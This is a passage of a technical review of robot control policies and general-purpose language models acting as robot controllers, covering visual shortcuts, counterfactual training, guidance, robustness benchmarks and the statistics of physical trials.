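The remedy supports this explanation. Mirroring left to right, which moves the objects in the image, gave 93% on the ordinary tasks, and adding a shift to the front-to-back version gave 97%. Varied demonstrations can therefore reduce performance if the policy's input doesn't show which variation applies.

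However, making the scenes distinguishable was not enough to solve the swap test. In these early runs, which trained on the Object suite alone, no mirrored version succeeded in more than 12% of trials after a swap. The 71% in the table came from training on all four suites with a different fine-tuning method, and it isn't clear which of those differences mattered.

### Existing demonstrations and a physical arm

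CALVIN is a simulated benchmark whose scenes contain the same drawer, slider, switch and button in different positions. Its demonstrations already show the same instruction carried out with different correct movements, so Chen and colleagues could test the paired loss without making new data. They trained π0.5 on three scenes and tested it on sequences of five tasks in a fourth. It completed all five tasks in 58% of sequences with ordinary training and in 76% when they paired the existing demonstrations.

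Developers get an 18-point gain without new recordings. The result complicates the explanation, because the original data already contained the distinction, but ordinary training didn't make full use of it. Chen and colleagues do not settle the reason. Pairing also changes how often the policy is trained on each example, and the two halves of a pair share the same random noise during training. They ran each version only once.

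An experiment on a physical UR5e arm kept the number of demonstrations at 400 but varied how they were divided among layouts. The standard policy trained on 100 demonstrations for each of four objects in one layout, while the ECT policies trained on 25 per object in each of four mirrored layouts. The table shows successful trials.

| Test | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts and paired loss |
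|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Reworded instruction | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Positions absent from training | 3 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

Chance could easily explain the difference between 30 and 35 successes, but not the difference between 3 and 30. Collecting more demonstrations of the same layout again made little difference. The single-layout policy succeeded in three of 50 trials at new positions when trained on the full set of demonstrations, and in one of 50 when trained on a quarter of them. These totals include ten trials with an unfamiliar can.

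Although the standard policy handled reworded requests almost perfectly, it failed nearly every time the objects were in new positions. But a simpler explanation for the ECT policies' success is that four layouts cover more of the table than one. Training a policy with four backgrounds and one layout would have shown whether visual variety alone could produce some of the gain. The experiment also tested new positions but not new pairings of scene and request, since every policy had practised fetching all four objects from the same table.

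### Varying the request

Breaking a scene shortcut requires demonstrations of different requests in the same scene. *CAST* (2025), by Glossop and colleagues, does this for robot navigation. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the method keeps the observation fixed and changes both the instruction and the action. Alternative actions are probably easier to generate for navigation than for manipulation, where a small error in a generated grasp can make the robot drop the object.

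Fang and colleagues tested this on a small scale with real demonstrations on a physical arm. In each scene, they gave the π0.5 model 20 demonstrations of the main task and zero, one or two of each alternative. For each number of alternative demonstrations, they tested four alternatives ten times each. Two asked for a cup in a different position and two for a different destination. The robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of the alternatives, 8 of 40 with one of each and 22 of 40 with two.

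A handful of recordings therefore made a large difference, but the gain was uneven. The policy scored eight out of ten for both new destinations but only two out of ten for the right-hand cup. Because it had practised these alternatives in one or two demonstrations, the result shows how few demonstrations it needs to learn another request and doesn't test how well it follows one it has never practised.

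### Strengthening the instruction at run time

Counterfactual action guidance, also from Fang and colleagues, leaves the trained policy alone and changes how the robot computes its actions. At each decision, it calculates one action from the images and the instruction, a_cond, and another from the images without the instruction, a_uncond. The robot then carries out

a = a_uncond + ω(a_cond − a_uncond).

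The difference in brackets is the effect of the instruction, and ω controls how much to amplify it. Setting ω to 1 gives the ordinary policy.

Suppose the soup is to the left of the gripper and the sauce is to the right. From the images alone, the policy would move 10 mm left, towards its familiar target. When someone asks for the sauce, it moves only 2 mm left, so the instruction has shifted the movement 8 mm to the right. Counting rightward movement as positive, ω = 1.5 gives

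−10 + 1.5 × (−2 − (−10)) = 2 mm,

and the gripper now moves towards the sauce. With ω = 3, it would move 14 mm, which might be too far. Fang and colleagues found that stronger guidance weakened the visual shortcut but eventually made manipulation less accurate. They settled on 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT.

Guidance can't work if the instruction has no effect on the action, because the difference it amplifies is then zero. If the new words merely disturb the movement, guidance makes the disturbance larger.

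The simpler version runs the same policy with a blank instruction to get a_uncond. A second version trains a separate model on only images and actions, and generally worked better. The table shows the second version's effect on LIBERO-CF, in per cent, averaged over the four suites.

| Policy | Touched requested object | Completed new task | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 30.8 → 46.3 | 13.2 → 21.7 | 60.9 → 36.2 |
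| π0 | 28.8 → 37.3 | 9.6 → 10.4 | 45.0 → 25.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 → 11.3 | 0.4 → 2.1 | 78.6 → 41.0 |

Guidance was much better at stopping the old task than at producing the new one. With OpenVLA-OFT, it cut the completion rate for the old task by almost 38 percentage points but raised success at the new one by less than two. With π0.5, assuming no trial completed both tasks, the share that completed neither rose from about 26% to 42%. Reporting only the old task's completion rate would make guidance look far more successful than it was.

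On the physical arm, guidance raised π0.5's average success by 17.2 points. But when the policy had no demonstrations of the four alternative tasks, success on three of them stayed at zero out of ten. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance can't supply a skill the policy lacks.

A training method common in image generation randomly removes the instruction so that one model learns to work with and without it. With this method, success on CF-Spatial fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, even with guidance. This fits the shortcut explanation, because when the scene already reveals the task, removing the instruction further trains the policy to act without it.

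### Training on disturbances

Robustness training gives the policy examples of the disturbances it should withstand. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests this by fine-tuning π0.5 on eight tasks, with ten demonstrations each, and evaluating it on eight others. This extra fine-tuning did not include the evaluation tasks, but π0.5's ordinary LIBERO training had already included their undisturbed versions.

| Disturbance | π0.5 | After robustness training |
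|---|---|---|
| Target moved | 61.9 | 68.8 |
| Receptacle moved | 71.0 | 73.2 |
| Obstacle in the path | 19.8 | 96.3 |
| Camera calibration changed | 8.1 | 20.8 |
| Robot's state changed | 78.7 | 91.7 |
| **Average** | **47.9** | **70.1** |

More than two-thirds of the 22-point average gain came from obstacles. With obstacles excluded, the average rises from 54.9% to 63.6%. Going around an obstacle is a different movement from the one π0.5 had practised, so the new demonstrations produced the largest gain where they supplied a missing behaviour. This resembles the ECT result, although the benchmark presents the training as a test of robustness.

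The retrained policy still did worst when the camera calibration changed, scoring 20.8%. Cosmos Policy scored 57.1% with the same change, without the extra training.

Robustness training on one benchmark may also fail to help on another. OpenVLA-OFT+ is OpenVLA-OFT with additional training on LIBERO-Plus data. On *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, it succeeded in 59.2% of trials with changes made before the start and 63.8% of those with changes made during the trial. A version trained jointly on the four original suites, without the LIBERO-Plus data, scored 59.3% and 64.3%.

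The failure to transfer is clearest for cameras. LIBERO-Plus includes moved cameras, yet OpenVLA-OFT+ still failed every trial on the Goal tasks when the camera was offset from the start. This may be partly because the two benchmarks don't always disturb the same cameras. A policy can evidently learn to tolerate particular disturbances without becoming robust in general.

Because *LIBERO-Pro2.0* never changes the goal, the 70.1% is no evidence that the retrained policy would fetch the sauce when someone asked for it.

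### Pretraining without words or without images

Two papers change pretraining in opposite ways to reduce visual shortcuts. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first trains the action expert without language, while *LA4VLA* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy without images.

Xu and colleagues begin from an inequality. Let v be the images, l the instruction and a the action. Then

I(a; l | v) ≤ H(l | v) ≤ ε,

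where I is how much the instruction reveals about the action once the images are known, and H is how uncertain the instruction remains given the images. If the scene nearly determines the instruction, ε is small, so a policy that ignores the words can fit the data almost as well as one that uses them. An action expert that starts from random values is likely to learn the simpler solution that ignores the words.

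Action expert pretraining (APT) first trains the action expert to predict actions from images alone while the vision-language model stays frozen. It then adds layers that take in the instruction and trains the whole policy. The rationale is that once the expert has learned what it can from the images, any further reduction in error has to come from the instruction.

The argument explains why the policy might start using the instruction, but not why the benefit should be large. The inequality still holds in the second stage, so using the instruction can reduce the error there by at most ε.

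The experimental evidence is stronger. In a simulated pick-and-place test, Xu and colleagues compared versions of their own model with and without first-stage pretraining. Pretraining raised success from 56% to 84% with unseen objects and from 66% to 92% with unseen containers. Asking for an unseen object changes the goal, so the gain on unseen objects is direct evidence of better task adaptation. A common alternative, which stops the action expert's errors from altering the vision-language model, made little difference by itself, with 58% success on unseen objects.

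On a physical arm, APT succeeded in 61 of 80 pick-and-place trials with unseen objects, compared with 36 for π0.5. The two policies also differ in their vision-language models, pretraining data and action coordinates, so pretraining the expert may not account for the whole gap.

APT's results on LIBERO-PRO are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues report that π0.5 scored 0% or 1% on new tasks in every suite, whereas Chen and colleagues measured between 11% and 53% once the policy received the correct instruction. The lower scores probably reflect the fault in the released code, so APT's apparent advantage over π0.5 is unreliable. APT's effect on robustness seems modest. It scored 71.6% on LIBERO-Plus, almost the same as X-VLA, and only 31.8% when the camera moved.

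LangForce, from Lian, Yu and colleagues, addresses the same problem by changing the training objective. According to Xu and colleagues, it estimates the likely actions with and without the instruction and rewards the policy for increasing the information shared between instruction and action. The inequality limits this approach too, because in a suite where the scene determines the instruction, there is almost no such information to gain, however strongly the objective rewards it.

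Strengthening the link between words and actions may make a policy worse at adapting to new layouts. LangForce succeeded in only 2% to 11% of LIBERO-PRO trials after objects had changed position, while π0.5 succeeded in 17% to 38% on three of the four suites. Xu and colleagues suggest that the stronger link suppresses the visual cues a policy needs to adapt. This is only a possibility because the models also differ in other ways, but it is a reason to test layout and goal changes together.

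Lin and colleagues cut existing robot demonstrations into clips of short actions such as lifting, pressing and moving left. A vision-language model proposed the segments and their descriptions, and people checked them. This produced 33,116 usable clips from 9,560 recordings. The policy first learned to predict each clip's movement from the description and the robot's position, without images, and then trained on complete tasks with images.

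The comparison controls well for the data, because another version of the policy was pretrained on the same clips with the images included. On a physical arm, the robot had to press one of four buttons, put a book in one of three places on a shelf, or put a drink in one of nine cells. Each task's targets shared a scene, so the robot needed the instruction to choose among them. Average success was 38.3% without pretraining, 48.3% after pretraining with images and 81.7% after pretraining without them. The scores don't measure how the policy would handle a target left out of fine-tuning.

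Lin and colleagues also report that pretraining without images made their policy more robust to image noise, but its higher score under noise mainly reflects a higher score to begin with. On the two tasks they tested, noise lowered the score of the version pretrained without images from 90.0% to 67.5%, a loss of 22.5 points, and that of the version pretrained with images from 52.5% to 42.5%, a loss of 10 points. Each figure comes from 40 trials, so these losses are imprecise, but they aren't evidence that pretraining without images made the policy less sensitive to noise.

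Removing the words and removing the images can both help, perhaps because either change lets the policy learn to move better before it has to combine the two inputs. If so, some of the benefit would come from better motor skill rather than a weaker shortcut. A target-replacement test that recorded which object the robot went for could help separate these explanations.

### What each method improves and what it costs

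When a developer knows the new task in advance, the robot can also practise it. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a policy on as little as one demonstration, then freeze it and train a small network to correct its actions. The network learns by trial and error from a signal that shows only whether the task is complete. This improved a policy on a physical two-armed robot after about six hours of practice, although tasks that need a new manipulation strategy remained difficult. The method can teach a robot a new goal, but it can't help the robot respond immediately to an unfamiliar request.

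The studies used different policies and tests, so the gains in the table below don't rank the methods.

| Method | Clearest improvement | Result on new goals | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivariant Counterfactual Training | Objects in new positions | 21% to 28% on LIBERO-PRO | Demonstrations in rearranged scenes, unless the data already contain pairs |
| Counterfactual action guidance | Going for the requested object | 13% to 22% on LIBERO-CF (π0.5) | A second model, 1.9 times the memory and 1.7 times the computing delay |
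| Robustness fine-tuning | Avoiding obstacles | Not tested | Demonstrations of the disturbances |
| Action expert pretraining | Unseen objects and containers | 56% to 84% on unseen objects | An extra training stage on large robot datasets |
| Language-action pretraining | Choosing among targets in one scene | No separate score | Dividing, describing and checking thousands of clips |
| One demonstration and practice | One chosen task | Trains on the new goal | About six hours of robot time in the physical test |

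These methods act at different stages, so a developer could combine them. Fang and colleagues added guidance to the policies they had trained with zero, one or two demonstrations of each alternative request. Guidance raised the number of successful trials out of 40 from 3 to 8 for the policy trained with no demonstrations, from 8 to 20 with one and from 22 to 30 with two.

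## Physical trials of robot policies and general-purpose models

Physical trials are harder to repeat exactly than simulated ones because someone has to reset the table by hand, objects slip, and the camera image varies between trials. Few physical studies change a task's appearance, wording and required behaviour separately. Gao and colleagues did so in their trials of ★-Gen, their taxonomy of changes to a task, and these trials are the closest physical counterpart to the simulated benchmarks.

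### Fifty-five changes to four tasks

Gao and colleagues built a replica of a sink scene from Bridge V2, a public dataset of robot demonstrations. The base tasks were to put a carrot on a plate, put a knife on a plate, turn a pot upright and put a plate in the sink. The first two tasks shared one starting arrangement and the last two shared another, so a policy had to use the instruction to select the right task.

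The trials covered three VLA models, OpenVLA, a much smaller relative called MiniVLA, and an independent reimplementation of π0. All three had been trained on Bridge V2 and were then trained further on 10 or 50 demonstrations of each base task. Each model was tested five times on each of the four base tasks and 55 changed versions of them, for a total of 885 trials. The table gives success rates in per cent, calculated from the published counts for each condition.

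| Change | Example | Trials | OpenVLA | MiniVLA | π0 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "put carrot on plate" | 60 | 70 | 95 | 90 | 85 |
| Visual, same camera position | red sink | 165 | 49 | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Visual, moved camera | new viewpoint | 60 | 0 | 15 | 25 | 13 |
| Semantic | "put the orange object on the plate" | 240 | 25 | 20 | 33 | 26 |
| Visual and behavioural | carrot further away | 240 | 45 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
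| Semantic and behavioural | "put carrot in sink" | 60 | 30 | 35 | 15 | 27 |
| All three | a ball instead of the carrot | 60 | 20 | 15 | 20 | 18 |

New colours and extra objects reduced these policies' successes by about a quarter, while moving the camera eliminated most of them. New goals in the same scene were also hard, and the 27% success rate overstates how well the policies handled them, because 13 of the 16 successes came from one request, "put carrot in sink". The policies succeeded in 3 of 45 trials on the other three requests, such as "rotate knife clockwise". Bridge V2 includes a similar instruction to put a cup in a sink, which may explain the higher success rate on the carrot request.

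Gao and colleagues recorded only whether the arm succeeded, so their scores, unlike the results of the physical target-replacement trials described earlier, don't distinguish between choosing the wrong task and failing at the right one.

The semantic category combines easy and hard rewordings. The policies succeeded in 47% of trials when only the verb changed, as in "lift carrot and place on plate", and in 19% when the instruction described the object or misspelled its name. No policy put the carrot on the plate when asked for "the object that is the same color as a basketball". When the task was to put the plate in the sink, the policies succeeded in 11 of 15 trials with the original wording and in none of 60 with other wordings. The appendix gives one of those other wordings as "put plait on plate". If the robot received those words, the trials tested a wrong destination as well as a misspelling.

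Gao and colleagues conclude that policies cope better with purely visual changes than with changes in behaviour, and they advise researchers to give visual changes other than camera position a lower priority. The detailed counts support this less clearly for layout changes. Policies succeeded in 53% of trials when objects moved and 62% when the table was lower, compared with 61% for visual changes that left the camera in place, and chance could explain these differences. The low success rate in the visual and behavioural category came mostly from objects of a new size or shape, where success fell to 23%.

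The 53% for moved objects is also much higher than most of the LIBERO-PRO scores after a swap. None of the physical changes swapped two objects, so a policy that headed for the usual area and corrected its approach could often find the right target.

### What three policies can establish

If a policy copes well with new table colours, does it also cope well with new requests? Gao and colleagues tried to answer this by correlating scores across policies. They grouped the changes into more specific types, which they call axes, such as changes to the scene's appearance or to the camera's position. For two axes on which policy i scores xᵢ and yᵢ, the correlation is

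r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²],

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It is 1 if the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

The average correlation between axes was 0.84 within the visual category, 0.36 within the visual and behavioural category, −0.07 within the semantic category and 0.87 within the semantic and behavioural category. It was 0.02 between axes from different categories. These correlations are very weak evidence that robustness to appearance and responsiveness to requests are separate abilities, because each is based on only three policies.

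The correlation of 0.87 comes from a single pair of axes, new destinations and new actions. OpenVLA, MiniVLA and π0 succeeded in 5, 5 and 3 of ten trials with new destinations, and in 1, 2 and 0 of ten with new actions. One more success by π0 on new actions would have lowered the correlation to 0.50. Even if the two sets of scores were unrelated, a sample of three policies would show a correlation of at least 0.87, positive or negative, about a third of the time (assuming normally distributed scores).

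The average is 0.02 because strong positive and negative correlations largely cancel out. Scores with a moved camera have a correlation of −0.80 with scores for new destinations and 0.72 with scores for instructions that identify an object by its location. Both figures are weak evidence because they come from only three policies.

Gao and colleagues also compared variants of the models on the carrot and knife tasks to find out which design choices helped. Each category in the table has eight conditions, with five trials each. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the design choice had no effect. The last four p-values come from the paper, and the first three come from applying the same paired test to the paper's counts.

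| Comparison | Category | Successes out of 40 | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA trained on Bridge V2 → on a larger mixture | Visual | 12 → 21 | 0.007 |
| Same | Semantic | 15 → 22 | 0.11 |
| Same | Visual and behavioural | 17 → 19 | 0.6 |
| Language model of 0.5 billion → 7 billion parameters | Semantic | 7 → 15 | 0.10 |
| Adding questions about images to OpenVLA's training | Visual | 12 → 18 | 0.048 |
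| Same | Semantic | 15 → 17 | 0.63 |
| Compressed action chunks in MiniVLA | Visual | 15 → 25 | 0.049 |

The paper itself reports that the larger data mixture raised success on visual and behavioural changes from 22% to 48% (p = 0.028). But those averages and the test statistic match its results for the model trained on the larger mixture before and after it received demonstrations of the base tasks. The reported gain therefore seems to measure the benefit of those demonstrations. More varied data helped with visual changes, but the counts show almost no benefit when the required movement changed.

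A language model 14 times as large doubled the number of successes with altered instructions. This difference may well be important, but eight conditions are too few to be confident. Co-training on image questions improved performance on three of the four semantic axes but made the policy worse at identifying objects by their properties. Results with p-values just below 0.05 are also uncertain, because the team ran several tests and compared only one trained model of each kind. D'Amour and colleagues found that models that differ only in their random seed can behave differently under stress tests.

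### Developers' trials and shared rankings

Gao and colleagues ran a further 390 trials on two-armed robots, covering 17 base tasks, such as folding a dress, and 68 changes to them. They compared a policy trained with diffusion, a reimplementation of π0 and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device. All three learned from a private dataset of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The Google model consistently made the most progress. It also coped with instructions translated into another language, while the other two failed almost entirely.

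Google DeepMind had chosen these test conditions to evaluate its own Gemini Robotics model, and three of the paper's six authors work there. Each policy averaged fewer than two trials per condition. The trials varied lighting, scene appearance, wording, object positions and object shapes, but no trial set a different goal in the same scene. The success with translated instructions is therefore evidence only of robustness.

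Other developers report even less about this distinction. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence tested its policies on tasks proposed by an outsider, Benjie Holson, so the company could not choose only tasks its robots did well. On average, the policies succeeded in 52% of trials and made 72% of the required progress. A comparison model without robot pretraining never succeeded. But the company collected new demonstrations for each task, usually less than nine hours' worth, so the 52% measures how well its model learns a chosen task. The figure also doesn't separate any difficulty with instructions from any difficulty with surroundings.

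Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* describes the company's newer robot models as able to figure out new situations "on the fly". This is the developer's own description, and it doesn't show how often the robot would follow a new request in a familiar scene.

RoboArena, which Nvidia developed with universities including Stanford and Berkeley, ranks policies on physical robots. Volunteers compare two policies at a time. In June 2026, according to The Star's *A Chinese robotics start-up beat Nvidia on a global AI ranking* (2026), Spirit v1.6 led with 1,924 points, ahead of two Nvidia models with 1,881 and 1,763. If the ranking uses the usual Elo scale, the chance that a policy with rating R₁ beats one with rating R₂ is

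1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

Spirit's 43-point lead would then mean that it wins about 56% of comparisons with the runner-up. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some volunteer teams often didn't finish their assigned evaluations, and that the leaderboard now marks policies with few comparisons, including Spirit's. A single rating also can't show whether a policy won because it understood more requests or because it handled objects better.

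### General-purpose models at the controls

Since September 2026, researchers have also connected robots to general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude, which take in text and images but were not built for robots. The model uses camera images to select the gripper's next position, or writes a program to do so. Conventional software then calculates the joint angles and moves the arm. These models were not trained on scenes that were each paired with a single request, so they have less opportunity to learn to infer the task from the scene alone, the shortcut that misleads policies on LIBERO.

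*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports the most direct physical test of whether LLMs follow requests when controlling a robot. The data company Toloka set up a two-armed robot and two tests with 20 fixed scenes each. One test had a single object and a single container. In the other, the robot had to choose the named object from three and put it in the correct one of two containers.

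When GPT-6 Astra chose the movements directly, it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials (90%) in the harder test, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 68% and 99%. Picking an object and a container at random would have succeeded at most one time in six, so the model must have been using the request. Toloka chose the scenes and also built the system.

Success depended heavily on how the model controlled the robot. A program that Astra wrote in advance succeeded in 60% of trials on the easier test and 30% on the harder one. It was good at identifying the right object, with help from a separate image-segmentation model, but failed almost every time on unusual shapes such as clamps. When Astra instead chose from a fixed menu of movements, it succeeded in only 25% of trials on the easier test. A failure may therefore result from the interface between model and robot, and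 be only weak evidence of what the model understood.

Other physical trials suggest that precise contact is a particular weakness. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese press report, says that Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Both instructions are simple, so misunderstood language is unlikely to explain the second result. When Astra controlled a four-legged robot's walking directly, at 50 commands per second, it kept up for only five seconds.

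Commentators have drawn larger conclusions from demonstrations. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee got Astra to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, with a good result after five iterations. The demonstration shows that the system can do the task at least once, but provides no success rate or comparison with a trained policy.

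### Better at requests than at movements?

If general-purpose models understand requests well but move badly, their weaknesses would be roughly the opposite of those of the policies that move smoothly but deliver soup when asked for sauce. RoboColiseum, a simulated platform with 78 tasks, allows a comparison because it scores instruction following, spatial understanding, manipulation and adaptation to disturbances separately.

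Sina Tech's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026) reports the October results for four general-purpose models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28 overall and GPT-6 Astra 75.99, just behind the specialised policies Paimon (77.54) and HiDream-O1-Embodied (76.92). On instruction following and spatial understanding, Opus, Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol beat the best specialised policy. On manipulation, the general-purpose models scored 38.79 to 46.70, while the specialised policies scored 63.20 to 66.13.

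This supports the idea of opposite weaknesses, but poor movement wasn't the only problem. When the platform dropped camera frames, blocked the lens or added noise, Sol's instruction-following score fell from 95.50 to about 18. Astra lost about 32 points, Gemini 4 Argon about 26 and Opus about 20. Unlike a policy that ignores its instruction, Sol adapts well to different tasks when images are clear, but it isn't robust to degraded images.

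The models were also slow. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* gives Astra's average as 32.5 minutes per task in a supplementary test of ten tasks. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, the average rose to 58.3 minutes, the number of planning decisions more than doubled, and success fell from 90% to 80%. The fall in success could be a single task out of ten, so the extra time is better evidence that the feedback helped. In another test, Astra fitted blocks into a box in all four layouts when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in two when it didn't. In the two failures, it picked up the block but then kept repeating similar movements.

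Wallstreetcn concludes that the models are clever but clumsy and lack physical common sense. Only the gap in manipulation scores was measured. The claim about common sense comes from an example in which Astra held a pot awkwardly until the researchers added advice on how to grasp it. The advice helped in that one case, but it could also have helped if the model knew how people hold pots and couldn't turn that knowledge into gripper positions.

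*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, shows in more detail which tasks go well. It presents a simulated test from November, a follow-up to AA-Robotics, the test with physical arms that the organisation previewed in October. In the simulation, models control a humanoid robot with two three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model has five practice episodes and can keep only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and task details.

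GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra always played the requested melody on a toy piano and showed the correct sum on an abacus. These results are good evidence of task adaptation, because the melody changes from scene to scene and repeating the practised movements wouldn't work. But the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. The new scenes change the surroundings and the goal together, so we can't tell from the overall scores how much each change reduced success.

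Robots' Last Exam, also from November 2026, tests models on complete jobs, such as making a latte, in simulated workplaces. Sina Tech's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) describes two versions of the exam's 16 workflows. The model controls either a pair of free-floating grippers and a camera, or a two-armed mobile robot whose joint limits restrict its movements. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five workflows with the floating grippers, Claude Opus 5.5 completed two and GPT-6.2 Astra completed one. None of the nine models completed any workflow with the robot's body.

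The comparison shows that joint limits made the jobs harder, although each model had only one attempt at each workflow. But the best model still failed 11 of 16 workflows without a body, and its attempts took about five hours on average. This is evidence against the press report's claim that the models' brains are ready for work and their bodies aren't. Long jobs are also hard to finish because every step must succeed. Opus completed 48.75% of 80 separate steps that started from a correct state. If a workflow had five such steps and each succeeded independently at that rate, Opus would finish fewer than 3% of workflows, even with perfect planning.

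Robots can also fail because the model controlling them misreads its surroundings. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models everyday situations, first as text and then as a simulated robot's surroundings. The models nearly always behaved well in text. When controlling the robot, they often failed to understand what was around them, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. A model can therefore give a good answer in text and still act badly in the same situation when controlling a robot. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the 30% isn't an estimate of ordinary behaviour.

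The weakness in manipulation isn't universal and may not last. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite two studies in which Astra beat leading VLA models at manipulation. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), general-purpose language models now hold the top two places in its index of robot benchmarks. On precision tasks, the leading system's odds of success rose 21-fold between August and November, after a year without measurable progress. The puzzle-piece result from September could already be out of date.

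### Checking the simulator, and counting the trials

Physical trials can test whether success in a simulator depends on the simulator's physics. Robots' Last Exam ran the same control programs in simulation and on a physical two-armed robot to pour water, wipe a whiteboard and lift a rubbish bag. The physical robot succeeded in 85.6% of its trials, and each task's success rate was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation. This is reassuring for those three tasks, but all three are shorter than the workflows in the exam.

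Simulated and physical tests may agree better on how policies rank than on how often they succeed. Nvidia reports that policies' rankings on RoboLab, its simulated benchmark, correlate strongly with their rankings on RoboArena. This helps in choosing between policies, but a policy that succeeds 28% of the time in the simulator may not succeed at the same rate on a real table.

Keeping everything constant except the condition being tested is much harder outside a simulator. Gao and colleagues periodically compared the live camera image with their training images and moved things back into place. They also recoloured the sink in software instead of painting it. The RoboColiseum team had less control in its trials with a physical arm. Astra repeatedly failed to fold a towel without depth measurements and succeeded with them, but the team had also changed some of the guidance, so depth may not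 explain all of the improvement.

The other problem is the small number of trials. Anthropic calls Claude "quite reliable" at the robot-dog tasks within its abilities, after running each task three times. Three successes out of three would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. A researcher needs about 200 trials per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 90%. Running that many in each of the 59 conditions in the Bridge V2 study would take 11,800 trials per policy instead of 295.

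## What the results justify trusting a controller to do

The world-action model LingBot-VA succeeded in 81.8% of trials when *LIBERO-Pro2.0* disturbed it during the task. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a different grocery in a familiar scene, it completed the new task in 1.3% of trials. The first result is a reason to trust the model with a task it has practised, even if someone nudges the basket partway through, but not to trust it to fetch a different item when asked.

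The two figures don't come from a controlled comparison. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* used eight tasks, two from each suite, while Jiang and colleagues used the ten Object scenes, and the two teams may have tested different trained versions of the model. But the model's ordinary scores were almost the same in both papers, at 98.5% and 99.6%, so a weaker version is unlikely to explain the 80-point gap.

In one *LIBERO-Pro2.0* test, the robot receives its instruction again in different words partway through the trial. LingBot-VA succeeded in 96.7% of these trials, but this doesn't show that it used the second instruction. The task stays the same, so a policy that ignored everything after the first instruction would do just as well.

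### Why fluent mistakes are hard to notice

Anyone watching can see that a robot has failed when it drops a can, but only someone who knows the request can tell that it has failed when it smoothly puts soup in the basket instead of sauce. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) monitors for erratic failures by checking whether successive action plans agree with each other, and for failures to advance the task by using a vision-language model to judge progress. A robot that fetched the wrong can without hesitating might well pass the consistency check.

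Controllers also make wrong choices in tests that aren't designed to mislead them. In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 193 failed trials of Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a VLA model, in the simulated kitchens of the RoboCasa365 benchmark. They estimate that the robot chose the wrong target in 24% of its failures, for example by turning the front-left knob when asked to turn on the rear-left burner, and that it lost track of the order of steps or its progress in another 19%. Clumsy or inconsistent movement was still the largest cause, at an estimated 53%.

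A wrong choice can also create a hazard. In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated 87 new instructions for a LIBERO-Goal scene by combining familiar phrases with the objects present. OpenVLA carried out or visibly attempted a task from its training in 43 of the 87 trials, and in 13 it did something hazardous that nobody had requested. After "put the rack in the stove", it turned the stove on and left it on. In a success rate, that trial would count the same as one in which the robot never moved.

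### Starting without a usable instruction

A robot may receive no usable instruction when speech recognition drops a sentence or picks up part of someone else's conversation. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested six checkpoints, or saved versions of trained policies, in this situation on LIBERO-Goal. They ran each instruction from the same 200 starting states. They counted the robot as holding still only if it touched nothing, completed no task and kept its gripper within 5 cm of where it began.

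With an empty instruction, all six checkpoints started moving in every trial. The table shows the percentage of trials in which they completed their assigned task with a normal instruction, and the percentage in which they completed any of the scene's ten tasks with an unusable one. Evo-1 is a small vision-language-action (VLA) model.

| Checkpoint | Normal instruction | Empty | "do something" | "xxx" |
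|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 90.0 | 86.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 96.0 | 43.5 | 51.5 | 49.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, Jang and colleagues' version | 92.5 | 63.0 | 60.5 | 63.0 |
| Evo-1 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 68.0 | 64.5 |
| FastWAM | 95.5 | 30.5 | 37.5 | 34.0 |
| SmolVLA | 75.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

An ordinary success rate would hide most of this behaviour. With an empty instruction, π0.5 completed the task assigned to the starting state in only 9.0% of trials, but it completed one of the ten tasks in 94.0%. SmolVLA completed almost no tasks, but it touched the stove first in 198 of 200 trials.

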